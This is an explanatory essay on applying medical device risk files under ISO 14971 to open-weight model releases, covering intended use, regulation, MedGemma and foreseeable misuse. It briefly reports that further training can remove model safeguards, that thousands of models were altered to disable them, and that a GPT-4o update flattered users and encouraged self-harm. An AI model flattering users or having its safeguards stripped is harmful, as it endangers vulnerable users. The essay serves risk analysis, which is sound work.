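# Adapting medical device risk management files to open-weight model releases

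## What a device risk file is, and what changes when model weights are published

The maker of a medical device, such as a pacemaker, a blood test or software that reads X-rays, keeps a risk management file. For each hazard the maker has identified, the file records how the maker analysed and evaluated the risk, what it did to control the risk and what risk remains. Makers usually follow ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The current, third edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019).

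An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People can use the same model to write poems, draft hospital discharge letters or run a fraud, and the organisation that published it (the releaser) will usually not know how it is being used. Device makers have decades of practice in recording and reducing the risks of products that have left their hands, so their risk file is an obvious method to borrow. But ISO wrote the standard for products with a stated purpose and a maker who keeps track of them, and published weights often have neither.

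### One hazard, followed through the file

The method depends on distinguishing four terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) describes a chain in which a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, which results in harm. For example, line voltage in a well-insulated wire is a hazard, but it hurts nobody unless some event exposes them to it.

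Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, divides risk management into six steps: a plan, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review, and activities during and after production. Van Vroonhoven works at Philips and convened the group that revised the standard. The example of a wire shows what each step adds to the file. It comes from the standard's companion guidance, the technical report ISO/TR 24971, where ISO (2020) uses it to explain probability. The guidance stops at the user's exposure to the voltage, so the later entries below draw on other sources and some invented details.

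The maker starts with the plan, which lists who does what, how the maker will check its controls, and how it will gather information once the device is in use. The plan also sets the criteria for acceptable risk before anyone knows the results, so that the results don't influence them.

Next the maker writes down the intended use, which typically covers the medical indication, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and the operating principle. For example, the wire might sit inside a machine that nurses operate on a hospital ward. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), device makers define the scope of safety by this intended use, whereas engineers in other fields often define it by an operating environment. The maker must also record reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that it did not intend but that can result from readily predictable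 human behaviour.

The next step is to identify the hazard, electricity, and the events that could bring someone into contact with it. In ISO's example, the insulation on the wire degrades and cracks, exposing the wire. A user connects the machine and turns it on. With certain control settings, the exposed wire carries line voltage. When the user opens the protective cover, this creates the hazardous situation, which is a person exposed to 220 volts.

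The probability of that whole sequence is P1. If the events are independent, P1 is the product of their separate probabilities. ISO attaches no figures to the events in its description, so take some invented ones. Over the life of the machine the insulation fails and bares the wire in 1 machine in 10,000, the user's settings put voltage on the bare wire in half of those, and someone opens the cover on 1 in 50 of the live ones. Then

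P1 = 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

A hazardous situation does not always cause harm, because the user may touch nothing, or may get a jolt but no injury. P2 is the probability that the situation leads to a particular harm. If one such situation in ten ends in serious injury, P2 is 0.1, and the probability of serious injury is P = P1 × P2, or one in ten million per machine. Minor burns have their own P2 and severity, so the file lists them as a separate risk. Van Vroonhoven warns against assessing only the worst outcome, since a milder harm that happens far more often can be the bigger risk.

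The independence condition can have a large effect on P1. Suppose the damaged wire also makes the machine misbehave, and the nurse opens the cover to find out why. The chance of an opened cover, given a bare wire, might then be one in two instead of one in fifty, which would raise P1 twenty-five-fold with no change to the machine. Two of the three factors in this calculation depend on what people on a ward do. The maker can measure insulation in a laboratory, but it has to learn from users how often covers are opened.

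The same chain applies to software. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* treats a tumour missed by a cancer screening program as a hazardous situation, not yet a harm. Whether harm follows depends on how the disease develops, so the probability of harm is the probability of a missed case multiplied by the probability that it leads to injury.

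The maker then compares the estimate with its criteria. If the risk is too high, the maker must control it, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. The first choice is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot arise, such as one where nobody can reach a live part. The second is a protective measure, such as a cover or an alarm. The third is information for safety, such as a high-voltage warning, an instruction or training. A checklist from Element, a testing company, shows what an entry can look like for a related fault, with a loose wire as the source, electric shock as the hazardous situation and an extra mechanical restraint as the control. The checklist also has questions on whether the maker has fitted the restraint and whether it works, and each answer refers to a numbered document in the file.

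These are separate checks, and ISO 14971 requires both. The maker must also look for risks that the control itself creates. For example, a badly placed clamp could wear through the insulation it is meant to protect. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the maker has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

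After addressing each hazard individually, the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk, because several small risks can add up to a large one. It tells users about the significant risks that remain. Before the first sale, it checks whether it has carried out the risk management plan, and an authorized person signs the resulting report.

The file stays open after that, and the maker has to actively collect information from users, the supply chain and public reports on similar products. If hospital technicians find cracked insulation in 3 machines out of 300, the first factor in the calculation is closer to one in a hundred than one in ten thousand, and the probability of serious injury rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. The maker then reopens the entry, reassesses the risk and may have to act on the machines already on the wards.

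The file must make each hazard traceable, so that a reader can go from the analysis to the evaluation, to the control and the proof that the control works, and on to the residual risk. ISO calls the file "a logical construct", so it can be an index that points to records kept elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "risk"

People who manage AI risk often use the word "risk" differently. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in devices, ISO (2026) notes that its general documents on AI, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894, define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, uses the same definition. ISO considers this definition useful for organisational or business risk management, but for healthcare it keeps the one based on the probability and severity of harm.

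The practical difference is whose losses count. An AI developer that assesses risk against its own objectives can properly list a delayed launch, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. An injury to a stranger counts only if the developer has made that stranger's safety one of its objectives. Under ISO 14971, the injury counts whatever the manufacturer's objectives, and business risk management is outside the standard's scope.

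Much of the current guidance for AI developers comes from the tradition that manages risks to an organization's objectives. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on ISO/IEC 23894 and the voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, but adds elements of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety, to put safety first. ISO 14971 also takes its definition of risk assessment from Guide 51, so the two traditions overlap. Still, a releaser's well-kept register of risks to its objectives may contain nothing that corresponds to P1, P2 or the severity of an injury.

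The EU's AI Act is closer to device practice because risk there also depends on the probability of harm. That probability depends on which event is counted. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, while other definitions of the event can make the probability look high. Device makers face the same choice. Van Vroonhoven lists probability per use, per procedure, per device, per hour of use and within a population.

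### What gives the standard its force

ISO 14971 is a consensus standard, not a law. In the United States, section 514 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to recognise such standards. A maker can then declare conformity with a recognised standard to meet part of the requirements for review before sale. The FDA recognised the third edition of ISO 14971 in late December 2019 (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*).

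In the European Union, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation requires device makers to run a continuous, systematic risk management process but does not prescribe a method, as *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* explains. The European version of ISO 14971 is a harmonised standard under that regulation and its counterpart for diagnostic tests, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

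ISO also says that suppliers and other parties in a device's life cycle may use the standard as guidance, as may makers of products "not necessarily medical devices in some jurisdictions". Its examples of such products include disinfectants and aids for people with disabilities, and a general-purpose language model is very different from both. The supplier route is more promising, because a releaser whose weights end up inside a device is part of that device's life cycle, whether or not it intended to be. The standard doesn't forbid a releaser from using the method outside medicine, but then no device regulator will ask to see the result.

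ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification for machine learning, in June 2026. It follows the clauses of ISO 14971 in order and gives guidance on matters such as data quality, bias and retraining, without adding new processes or requirements. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, which is a large gap in its scope.

NSF, a testing and certification organisation, criticised that boundary within weeks. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" and, read strictly, self-contradictory, because language models fit ISO's own definition of a machine learning model, which is a model that an algorithm has trained on data. The exclusion is not a contradiction, since a scope clause can leave out part of what a definition covers, and standards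 often do this. NSF's practical objection is stronger. Some real products are hard to classify, such as a classifier built on a foundation model, or a language model that may only answer from a fixed set of labels. Their makers will have to decide whether the exclusion applies and defend the decision in their own files.

NSF also says the guidance assumes a system with a bounded set of outputs, a definable correct answer, testable acceptance criteria and limited variation in its inputs. Most machine learning devices now on sale fit that description, but an open-weight language model meets almost none of these conditions.

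Despite the exclusion, a maker that puts a language model into a medical device still needs a risk management file under ISO 14971, but has to write it without ISO's guidance on the model. The FDA has not filled this gap so far through its list of recognized standards. The August 2026 update, FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026), has no new entry for risk management.

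### What a releaser gives up

In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the model's trained parameters, usually to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, with a licence and a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and tests. Other people can then run the model on their own machines, train it further, merge it with another model, compress it to fit a laptop, build a product on it or upload their altered copy for others to use.

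*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why publishing a model's weights makes its risks hard to manage. Users can easily switch off external filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Safety behaviour trained into the model lasts longer, but further training can remove it, sometimes even when the person training it means no harm. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The paper concludes that with enough data and further training, anyone can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious enough.

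The maker of the ward machine knows which hospitals it sells to, and it can refuse a sale or train the staff. A releaser of model weights can write conditions into a licence, but it seldom knows who has accepted them, and users may get their copy from a third party that dropped the licence.

A medical device carries its maker's warnings on the casing and in the manual. The warnings for an open-weight model are in its model card, which stays on the download page, so a patient using a chatbot built on the weights sees only what the integrator, the company that built the chatbot, decided to show.

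Medical devices and open-weight models can both be altered. Under ISO's definition of "manufacturer", a person who modifies a device without acting for its original maker, and offers it under their own name, should count as the manufacturer of the modified device and so take responsibility for it. This rule works when the modifier is identifiable and offers a product, but not when someone alters a model at home and keeps it there, or uploads a variant under a pseudonym and disappears.

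ISO expects a device maker to receive complaints and reports of injuries, ask users for feedback, and keep collecting this information after it has sold the last unit. A developer that keeps its weights private can collect comparable or better information, because every request passes through its own servers, where it can check who its customers are and watch for misuse. A developer that publishes its weights has download counts and whatever people choose to post in public. Casper and colleagues add that many people, often in several countries, may have changed a model before it reaches the user, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm.

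The most serious thing a developer loses by publishing model weights is the power to correct a mistake for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released the same year, which Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a better version or take the old files down, and either step will reach some users, but every existing copy will keep working.

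Device makers do not have full control either. Some users ignore the manual, and ISO's own guidance discusses a single-use device that people knowingly reuse. But anyone can examine open weights, unlike a sealed machine, so outsiders may find hazards that the releaser missed. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety research that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The releaser can only apply what outsiders find after release to the next version.

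Each of these losses affects a particular entry in the file. It is unclear what a releaser can write under intended use when strangers will decide the use. Hazard identification starts from that entry, so it is also unclear how the releaser can find the sequences of events that lead to harm in places nobody has described to it. In estimating risk, the releaser can measure how often the model gives a wrong dose, the counterpart of cracked insulation, but someone else would have to know how often a nurse acts on the answer and what then happens to the patient. Other open questions are which controls still work when the person holding the weights wants to remove them, and whose benefits should be weighed against the remaining risk. If an integrator becomes the manufacturer of whatever it builds, it is not settled which parts of the releaser's file it needs or who keeps the rest. The review before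 release becomes the last point at which the releaser can change its mind, and it is unclear how much evidence should be enough to pass it. After release, the questions are who finds out about failures and what they can still do about them.

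## Stating the intended use of a model that anyone can repurpose

A device maker states the intended use first because the rest of the file depends on it. Suppose software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays misses one cancer in ten and raises a false alarm for one in ten people without cancer. If family doctors use it on 1,000 patients with worrying symptoms, 50 of whom have cancer, it misses 5 cancers and about one alarm in three is correct (45 of 140). In a screening program where only 5 people in 1,000 have cancer, it misses one cancer for every 2,000 people, but only about one alarm in 23 is correct. The main worry with the same software has shifted from missed tumours to needless scans and biopsies, so the maker would need different controls and a different argument that the benefits justify the risk.

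### Trying to fill in the entry

ISO lists six typical elements of an intended use, and the manufacturer of a single-purpose product can specify all of them. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt imagine a lung cancer tool built on a language model. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray, then types questions about them. The table compares the intended use of this tool with what the releaser of a general-purpose model could honestly write.

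| Element | Lung cancer tool | General-purpose open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | Suspected lung cancer, to support a referral | None, or any condition a user asks about |
| Patients | Aged 40 to 85, with common symptoms | Anyone a user describes |
| Part of the body | Lungs | Any |
| User | A doctor in general practice | Anyone whose computer can run the model |
| Environment | A consultation, not emergency care | Anywhere, including offline |
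| Operating principle | Answers typed questions about records and X-rays | Predicts text from text, and sometimes from images |

The releaser can complete only the last row with any confidence, and even that entry may change when an integrator connects the model to a search engine or a patient database. Writing "any" in the other rows would be accurate but useless, because the hazards would then include every mistake in medicine. Outside medicine, the row for patients has to be widened to cover everyone the output might reach, including people who never use the model, such as someone who receives a scam email it wrote.

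Even a single hospital can find many uses for one model. Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center*, describe how 30 people at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, including clinicians from 11 departments, spent six months considering uses for language models and then ranked seven of them. They judged classifying incident reports the safest, with drafting discharge letters sixth and a chatbot to support clinical decisions last. In an earlier survey, the chatbot had been both the most popular idea and the best ranked. It fell only after the group had discussed each use in detail.

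These rankings are the opinions of volunteers at one hospital, who were probably keener on language models than their colleagues, and nobody measured harm. Still, the hospital could run all seven applications on the same weights, so a single risk rating for the weights would have to cover uses that the group placed at opposite ends of its safety ranking. Carra and colleagues also ask how anyone can comprehensively assess the chatbot's risk when users could ask it an unlimited number of questions.

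### What counts as evidence of intent

The intended use also decides whether software is legally a medical device. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) apply the American, British and European definitions to a tool that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. They answer "no" for the United States, "probable" for the United Kingdom and "possible" for the EU. They expect many language models to be similarly hard to classify, because a general model has no single purpose to test against the definition.

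In the United States, section 801.4 of Title 21 of the federal regulations currently defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). The FDA or a court can infer that intent from what those people say, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances of its distribution. Their knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose they neither label nor advertise it for can also count as evidence.

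If the FDA has already approved or cleared a device, or exempted it from review, it will not find a new intended use solely because the firm knows that health care providers use the device in an unapproved way. A releaser whose model has no such status cannot rely on this exception, although this does not mean that knowledge alone would turn its model into a device. The rule also requires a seller that intends a different use from its supplier's to provide labelling for the new use.

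A disclaimer helps a firm only if the other evidence is consistent with it. When the FDA revised its rule on intended use, some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence (Federal Register, 2021). The FDA refused, because a seller could then escape regulation by making no claims, or by printing a false statement such as "not for human use". It pointed to a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts marked "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs. Another seller was also convicted after his website offered products containing the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only".

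A closer parallel is a 1992 case in which a latex glove manufacturer argued that it had not meant its gloves for medical procedures. The court noted that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and that the cornstarch stored with them was of a type used only with medical gloves. It concluded that the gloves were medical devices.

None of these cases fits a general-purpose model well. Their buyers overwhelmingly used the product for the purpose the seller had disclaimed, but people use a general-purpose model for so many things that "not for medical use" may fairly describe what its releaser intended. The disclaimer becomes less convincing as other evidence builds up, for example if the releaser trains the model on X-rays, promotes it to hospitals or advertises its score on a medical exam.

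Some commenters objected to the FDA's use of design as evidence of intended use because they said it would discourage products with several uses. The FDA replied that this had long been its policy and had not held back new technology. One of its examples was a stent whose size suits a use other than the one its maker states. Design is harder to use as evidence for a language model, since the same design serves nearly every use. The FDA also said that it may not review a software function that the maker has locked, and that the maker must get any clearance it needs before unlocking the function. Users of an open-weight model can unlock functions themselves, for instance by training away the model's refusals to give a diagnosis.

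The FDA explains that it does not treat a drug company's extra safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the company intends that use, if the warnings are meant to protect patients who are receiving the drug for it anyway. If the same reasoning holds for models, a releaser can warn in detail about clinical misuse without creating evidence that it intends clinical use.

The EU relies more on the manufacturer's own words. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines the intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. On its face, this leaves less room to infer a purpose from design or from what customers do. According to Ong and colleagues, it is unclear how the regulation applies to a language model without a clear medical purpose, but an application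 built on one for a medical purpose would be a device. Carra and colleagues point out that this creates a practical problem for the application's maker, because the device requirements cover the whole development process and the developer of the underlying model most likely did not follow them. Even if it did, it may not have published the records.

### Starting from what the model can do

Onitiu and colleagues argue that a fixed intended use is the wrong starting point for language models in medicine, even when a provider has adapted the model to a medical task. They call the usual process, from intended use to monitoring, "forward-walking". They use their lung cancer tool to show how this process can fail at each stage.

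The first difficulty is that a prompt can change what the tool is used for. One doctor asks it to report on signs of lung cancer in an X-ray. Another asks it to use the patient's notes to rule out a lung abscess. The tool answers both, but the second answer requires it to distinguish between cancer, an abscess and empyema, a build-up of pus around the lung. In practice, it now serves patients with any lung disease, which is not what the provider specified. Both doctors also already had a suspicion, which the tool may confirm if the notes omit something.

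Suppose evaluators find that the tool invents symptoms, such as signs of pneumonia that appear nowhere in the patient's records, and then diagnoses empyema. To control this risk, the provider trains the tool further with human feedback. Such training can penalise obviously false statements, but it may miss these inventions because they are plausible descriptions of pneumonia that are untrue of this patient. The risk is also hard to estimate. If the provider cannot work out how often the errors lead to harm, device guidance lets it judge by severity alone. But treating every invention as the worst case would make the whole tool look unacceptable, and ranking them all as minor would hide the dangerous ones.

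A model can often do tasks that nobody trained it for, after a short instruction or a few examples. If doctors start using the model for other diseases or patient groups, the provider faces claims it has never validated. The provider might then need a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale in the EU.

Onitiu and colleagues propose an alternative, "backward-walking", that starts with the model's abilities. The provider picks a language task, such as answering questions about a patient's records, then asks what the model can do within it and which intended uses follow. The provider works out which questions the model can handle, how doctors have to phrase them and where this would meet a clinical need. It records what further training improved or left unchanged, and for which tasks the remaining risk is tolerable. It also plans how to monitor the product in use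 for errors that no training removes, such as invented facts. The provider then uses these answers to write or rewrite the intended use. Onitiu and colleagues present this as an addition to the existing process, not a replacement.

Part of Onitiu and colleagues' case against forward-walking depends on a loose use of "intended use". Under both the ISO and EU definitions, a doctor who asks about an abscess goes beyond the intended use but does not change it, because only the manufacturer's statements can do that. The risk management file already covers this as foreseeable misuse. The maker can also limit the tool to certain questions, as they suggest. They do have a good point that a maker that writes a narrow statement first and examines the model only within it is likely to miss uses that the interface encourages. However, their evidence is a hypothetical tool, and they do not try the method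 on a real one.

Applying the method to open weights splits the work between organisations. The releaser is well placed to do the first part, since it knows the training data and can test the model on many tasks before publishing it. It cannot specify how doctors should phrase their questions, because an integrator will design the screen on which they type. The integrator may also retrain the model, which would make the releaser's notes on the effects of training out of date. The integrator also has to monitor the model during use.

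Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that many open-source language models would count as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), the device standards' term for software not developed for the device that contains it. Their method guides only the device's manufacturer, and they leave the duties of the model's original developer to future research. The first part could still be useful to several parties, because integrators would not each have to start from nothing if a releaser published its capability tests in enough detail.

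One of their worries, that a tool may learn new symptoms or diseases once doctors are using it, needs adjusting for open weights. Downloaded weights do not change in use, so the releaser's original copy stays as it was tested. New behaviour comes from new prompts and connected tools, or from someone who trains a derivative.

For general harms, the second half of the analysis may never happen. A releaser can test whether its model writes convincing scam messages in several languages, and so learn that fraud is a likely use. But someone who downloads the model to commit fraud will not record who the victims are and what would protect them. The releaser then has to do more of the analysis itself, with less information than a hospital integrator would have.

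### What Google writes about MedGemma

MedGemma is a family of open-weight models that Google adapted to medical text and images. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, which covers models released in May and July 2025, presents them as a starting point for building healthcare applications. The intended users are developers in the life sciences and healthcare, who are responsible for adapting the model to "their specific intended use". Google does not intend the model's output to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and it asks developers to verify all output independently.

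Of the items on ISO's list, the card clearly identifies the user and describes the operating principle in detail, but it doesn't specify a condition, patients or setting. Google writes that developers can build on the model in any medical context. This would fail as the entry for a device, though it is fairly informative for a component. Google names the types of image it used in pre-training: chest X-rays, pathology slides, and photographs of skin and of the back of the eye. It also lists what it has not tested, including tasks that involve several images and multi-turn conversations. A developer planning a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms can therefore see that Google has not tested the kind of conversation central to the product. The safety tests used mostly English prompts, and the model may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than Gemma 3, the general model on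 which Google built it.

Other parts of the documentation encourage uses much closer to clinical practice. The sample code in the card tells the model that it is an expert radiologist and asks it to describe a chest X-ray. Google's overview page, *MedGemma*, says readers are "free to pursue any use case" within the terms, and suggests interviewing patients, triage and support for clinical decisions. The same page acknowledges that the model's image interpretation is not yet "clinical-grade". Google also suggests that careful prompting, without retraining, may be enough to adapt the model for some uses, provided that the developer validates the result just as thoroughly.

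These statements are consistent as long as a competent developer adapts the model before it is used on patients, but someone who runs the sample code on their own X-ray has no such developer. An American regulator applying section 801.4 could cite the medical training data and the radiologist prompt as evidence of a medical purpose. Google could reply that its audience is developers, that it has repeated its disclaimer on several pages, and that most of the work of making a device remains to be done. This defence seems better than the glove manufacturer's, because a developer does have to add a good deal before MedGemma is fit for clinical use. It would be weaker if Google learned that many clinics were using the model as downloaded.

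Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) requires anyone who copies or distributes the model to seek authorisation from health regulators "when applicable". The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the terms for the later version 1.5 as requiring device approval before anyone uses the weights directly to diagnose or treat patients. The wording is looser and leaves developers to find out whether they need approval. Developers are also solely responsible for the output and must cover Google's losses if their use of the model injures someone.

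The terms also forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to consider Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides that a developer's use may have this effect, it can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete every copy. This restriction is odd because it defines forbidden uses by their legal consequences for Google rather than by the danger to patients, and a developer cannot tell from it whether, say, a triage tool is allowed. In ISO 31000 terms, it manages a risk to Google's objectives, but it does not help an integrator identify hazards.

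Google wrote a much narrower statement for MedLM, an earlier medical model that it offered to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *MedLM model card* describes the model as a tool for answering questions and drafting summaries of existing documents, and requires the user to review, edit and approve the drafts. Health professionals may also use it for their own education. Google bars its use for any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose and for direct patient care. The statement gives a task, a type of user and a human check, which is enough to begin identifying hazards.

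The range of settings for MedGemma is still growing. On December 3, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor for building clinical tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that the new model can query patient records, calculate clinical scores and call on other software. The larger version is for hospital servers and private clouds, and the smaller one runs on phones, laptops and offline workstations in clinics. A single entry for the environment would now have to cover both a teaching hospital and an offline phone.

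### Whether the restrictions stay with the weights

A releaser can write limits on use into its licence and require every recipient to pass them on, as Google does, but most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the licences of the top 500 models and finds that 61.4% have permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, 17.8% have custom licences that include a use policy, and another 3.4% have Google's Gemma licence with its separate use policy. The paper describes permissive licences as fundamentally incompatible with restrictions on use. A statement such as "not for clinical use" in the model card of an Apache-licensed model is therefore advice, not a licence condition.

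Where restrictions exist, they tend to disappear as people build on the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares parent and child models among 2 million models on Hugging Face and finds that licences mostly change in one direction, from commercial towards permissive or copyleft, which lets people share a modified work only under the same terms. The Gemma licence is at the start of this sequence, so derivatives tend to move away from it, even though it requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

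The drop is steepest when a model is built into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traces models into the code repositories that use them. Only 0.4% of repositories kept the obligations when the model had a machine learning licence with restrictions on use, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences and 91.9% for permissive licences, which impose few obligations.

The 0.4% needs careful reading because a repository's licence normally covers its own code. A permissive licence there does not prove that the developer ignored the model's terms or that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. A restriction also does not necessarily lapse in law when a later licence omits it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts a licence conflict when a model has a Responsible AI Licence, which prohibits harmful uses, and its derivative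 has some other licence. But a developer who finds only the derivative has little reason to look for a restriction that its page omits. A releaser that relies on its licence to keep a model out of clinics should therefore still list clinical use in its risk management file as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

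## Identifying hazards without knowing the setting

Once a releaser has listed clinical use as foreseeable misuse, it still has to work out what could go wrong in clinical settings and anywhere else someone might run the model. Device makers have several ways of identifying hazards, but most rely on knowing who will use the device and where.

### How a device maker looks for hazards

The maker begins with the characteristics of the device that could affect safety. ISO provides questions to help with this but warns makers not to treat them as a checklist. It also suggests reading accident reports on similar devices. A device can be hazardous even when it has no fault, since a defibrillator has to deliver an electric shock and a scalpel has to be sharp.

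ISO separates random faults, such as a part wearing out, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design, manufacture or labelling. A systematic fault stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. One of ISO's examples is a hepatitis test whose antibody fails to detect some variants of the virus, so the fault appears only when someone with one of those variants is tested. A language model's errors are mostly systematic because weights do not wear out, although the same question can get different answers on different runs. To find these errors, the maker has to find the inputs that trigger them, and those inputs come from users.

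Makers therefore watch people use the product. In a simulated-use test, nurses or patients try out a prototype while the maker notes where they slip, misunderstand something or take a shortcut. ISO expects the maker to get better at anticipating misuse with each round of design.

IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, describes a similar routine for software in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). It suggests taking one characteristic at a time, asking why it matters to the intended use, and then looking for hazardous situations that could follow from deliberate design choices as well as from failures. In its worked example, software reads health records and flags people who may have prediabetes, and a clinician reviews each flagged case. One of the questions is whether a user is in the loop. The answer is yes, but the clinician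 sees only the flagged patients, so nobody checks for missed cases.

These answers depend so much on the setting that IMDRF treats two identical products with different intended contexts as distinct devices. On that view, one set of published weights is as many devices as it has uses. In its draft guidance on machine learning, ISO also wants the risk team to include someone who understands the clinical workflow and the environment where the device will run. A releaser can hire a nurse to advise on hospital wards, but it would also need advisers from schools, call centres, banks and police stations, and it would still be guessing which settings mattered.

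A releaser can identify some hazards without knowing where a model will be used. It can simulate a few likely uses. It can also study accidents involving earlier models, which have many of the same users and weaknesses, if somebody has recorded those accidents.

### How far foreseeable misuse reaches

ISO's guidance gives the example of a single-use device. The maker expects some people to reuse it, so it warns against this in the accompanying documents and describes the harm that could result. Usability tests show that, with this warning, users know how to use the device correctly and understand the risk of reusing it, but that some are likely to reuse it anyway.

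Usability engineers can treat deliberate reuse of a single-use device as abnormal use and leave it out of their own process, because no change to the user interface would control the risk. But it stays in the risk management file. The maker has to analyse the risk, compare it with the criteria for acceptable risk and perhaps add a control elsewhere, such as a part that breaks after the first use. A maker therefore cannot drop a hazard by showing that it warned people and they understood.

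People who reuse a device usually want to treat a patient, so the definition covers them more clearly than it covers someone who downloads a model to defraud pensioners.

The wording of ISO's definition favours including people who misuse a model deliberately, because it depends only on whether the behaviour is readily predictable, whatever the motive. ISO's guidance also lists "intentional acts of misuse" separately from slips and mistakes. A risk management file can already cover attacks by strangers, because ISO counts security weaknesses among the causes of hazardous situations, for example when tampering makes a device show the wrong laboratory result.

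There is a reasonable case that the methods device makers use to analyse misuse do not extend to deliberate abuse. A scalpel maker, for example, is not expected to analyse stabbings. The causes of misuse that ISO lists are poor working culture, inadequate perception of risk, limited knowledge of the consequences and unclear procedures, which are problems of careless or hurried staff. A maker can watch nurses in a usability test, but fraudsters will not take part in one, and they change their methods when a control gets in their way.

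The scalpel is a weak precedent, though. Stabbings are predictable, and the maker can ignore them mainly because attackers can easily get other knives. A model that can guide a novice through a cyberattack may be harder to replace. It seems right to list the hostile uses that already happen often, such as fraud and the removal of safeguards, as foreseeable misuse. An attack that nobody has tried is harder to call "readily predictable". A releaser may still want to analyse it because the harm could be very large, but ISO's definition gives little help in choosing which untried attacks to consider.

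### A feeding line joined to a vein

ECRI (2017), a patient safety organisation, lists several deaths from misconnected feeding tubes. In one case, someone connected a feeding tube to a pregnant woman's intravenous line. Liquid food flowed into her bloodstream, and she and her 35-week fetus died.

A feeding tube could be connected to an intravenous line even when both worked as their makers intended, because both had a Luer connector, a small standard fitting used on many kinds of equipment. A single patient in a coronary care unit could have as many as 40 of these connectors, according to ISO's *Small-bore connectors for liquids and gases in healthcare applications* (2025).

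A company that tested its own feeding tube would have found that it worked. The hazard appeared only when another company's product was at the same bedside, and that company could also have tested its product carefully without finding anything wrong. The makers could have learned about the hazard from accident reports, but the reports were incomplete.

ECRI's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported* is the fullest summary of the evidence. A 2010 review found 116 published cases of misconnected feeding lines, in which 21 patients died. *The lingering safety menace* (Ethington, Volpe and colleagues, 2024) added 96 newer cases, of which 4% were fatal and another 69% caused harm. Published cases cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, and the smaller share of deaths among the newer cases could reflect safer treatment or a change in which cases doctors choose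 to write up.

ECRI also describes a survey of 261 clinicians in 2023 and 2024, 47% of whom knew of a misconnection or near miss in their organisation. The true share could be lower, because a trade association that promotes the new connectors helped with the survey and clinicians who knew of an incident may have been more likely to respond. The reporting figure is more useful here. In 79% of the incidents, either nobody had told an outside body or the clinician did not know whether anyone had.

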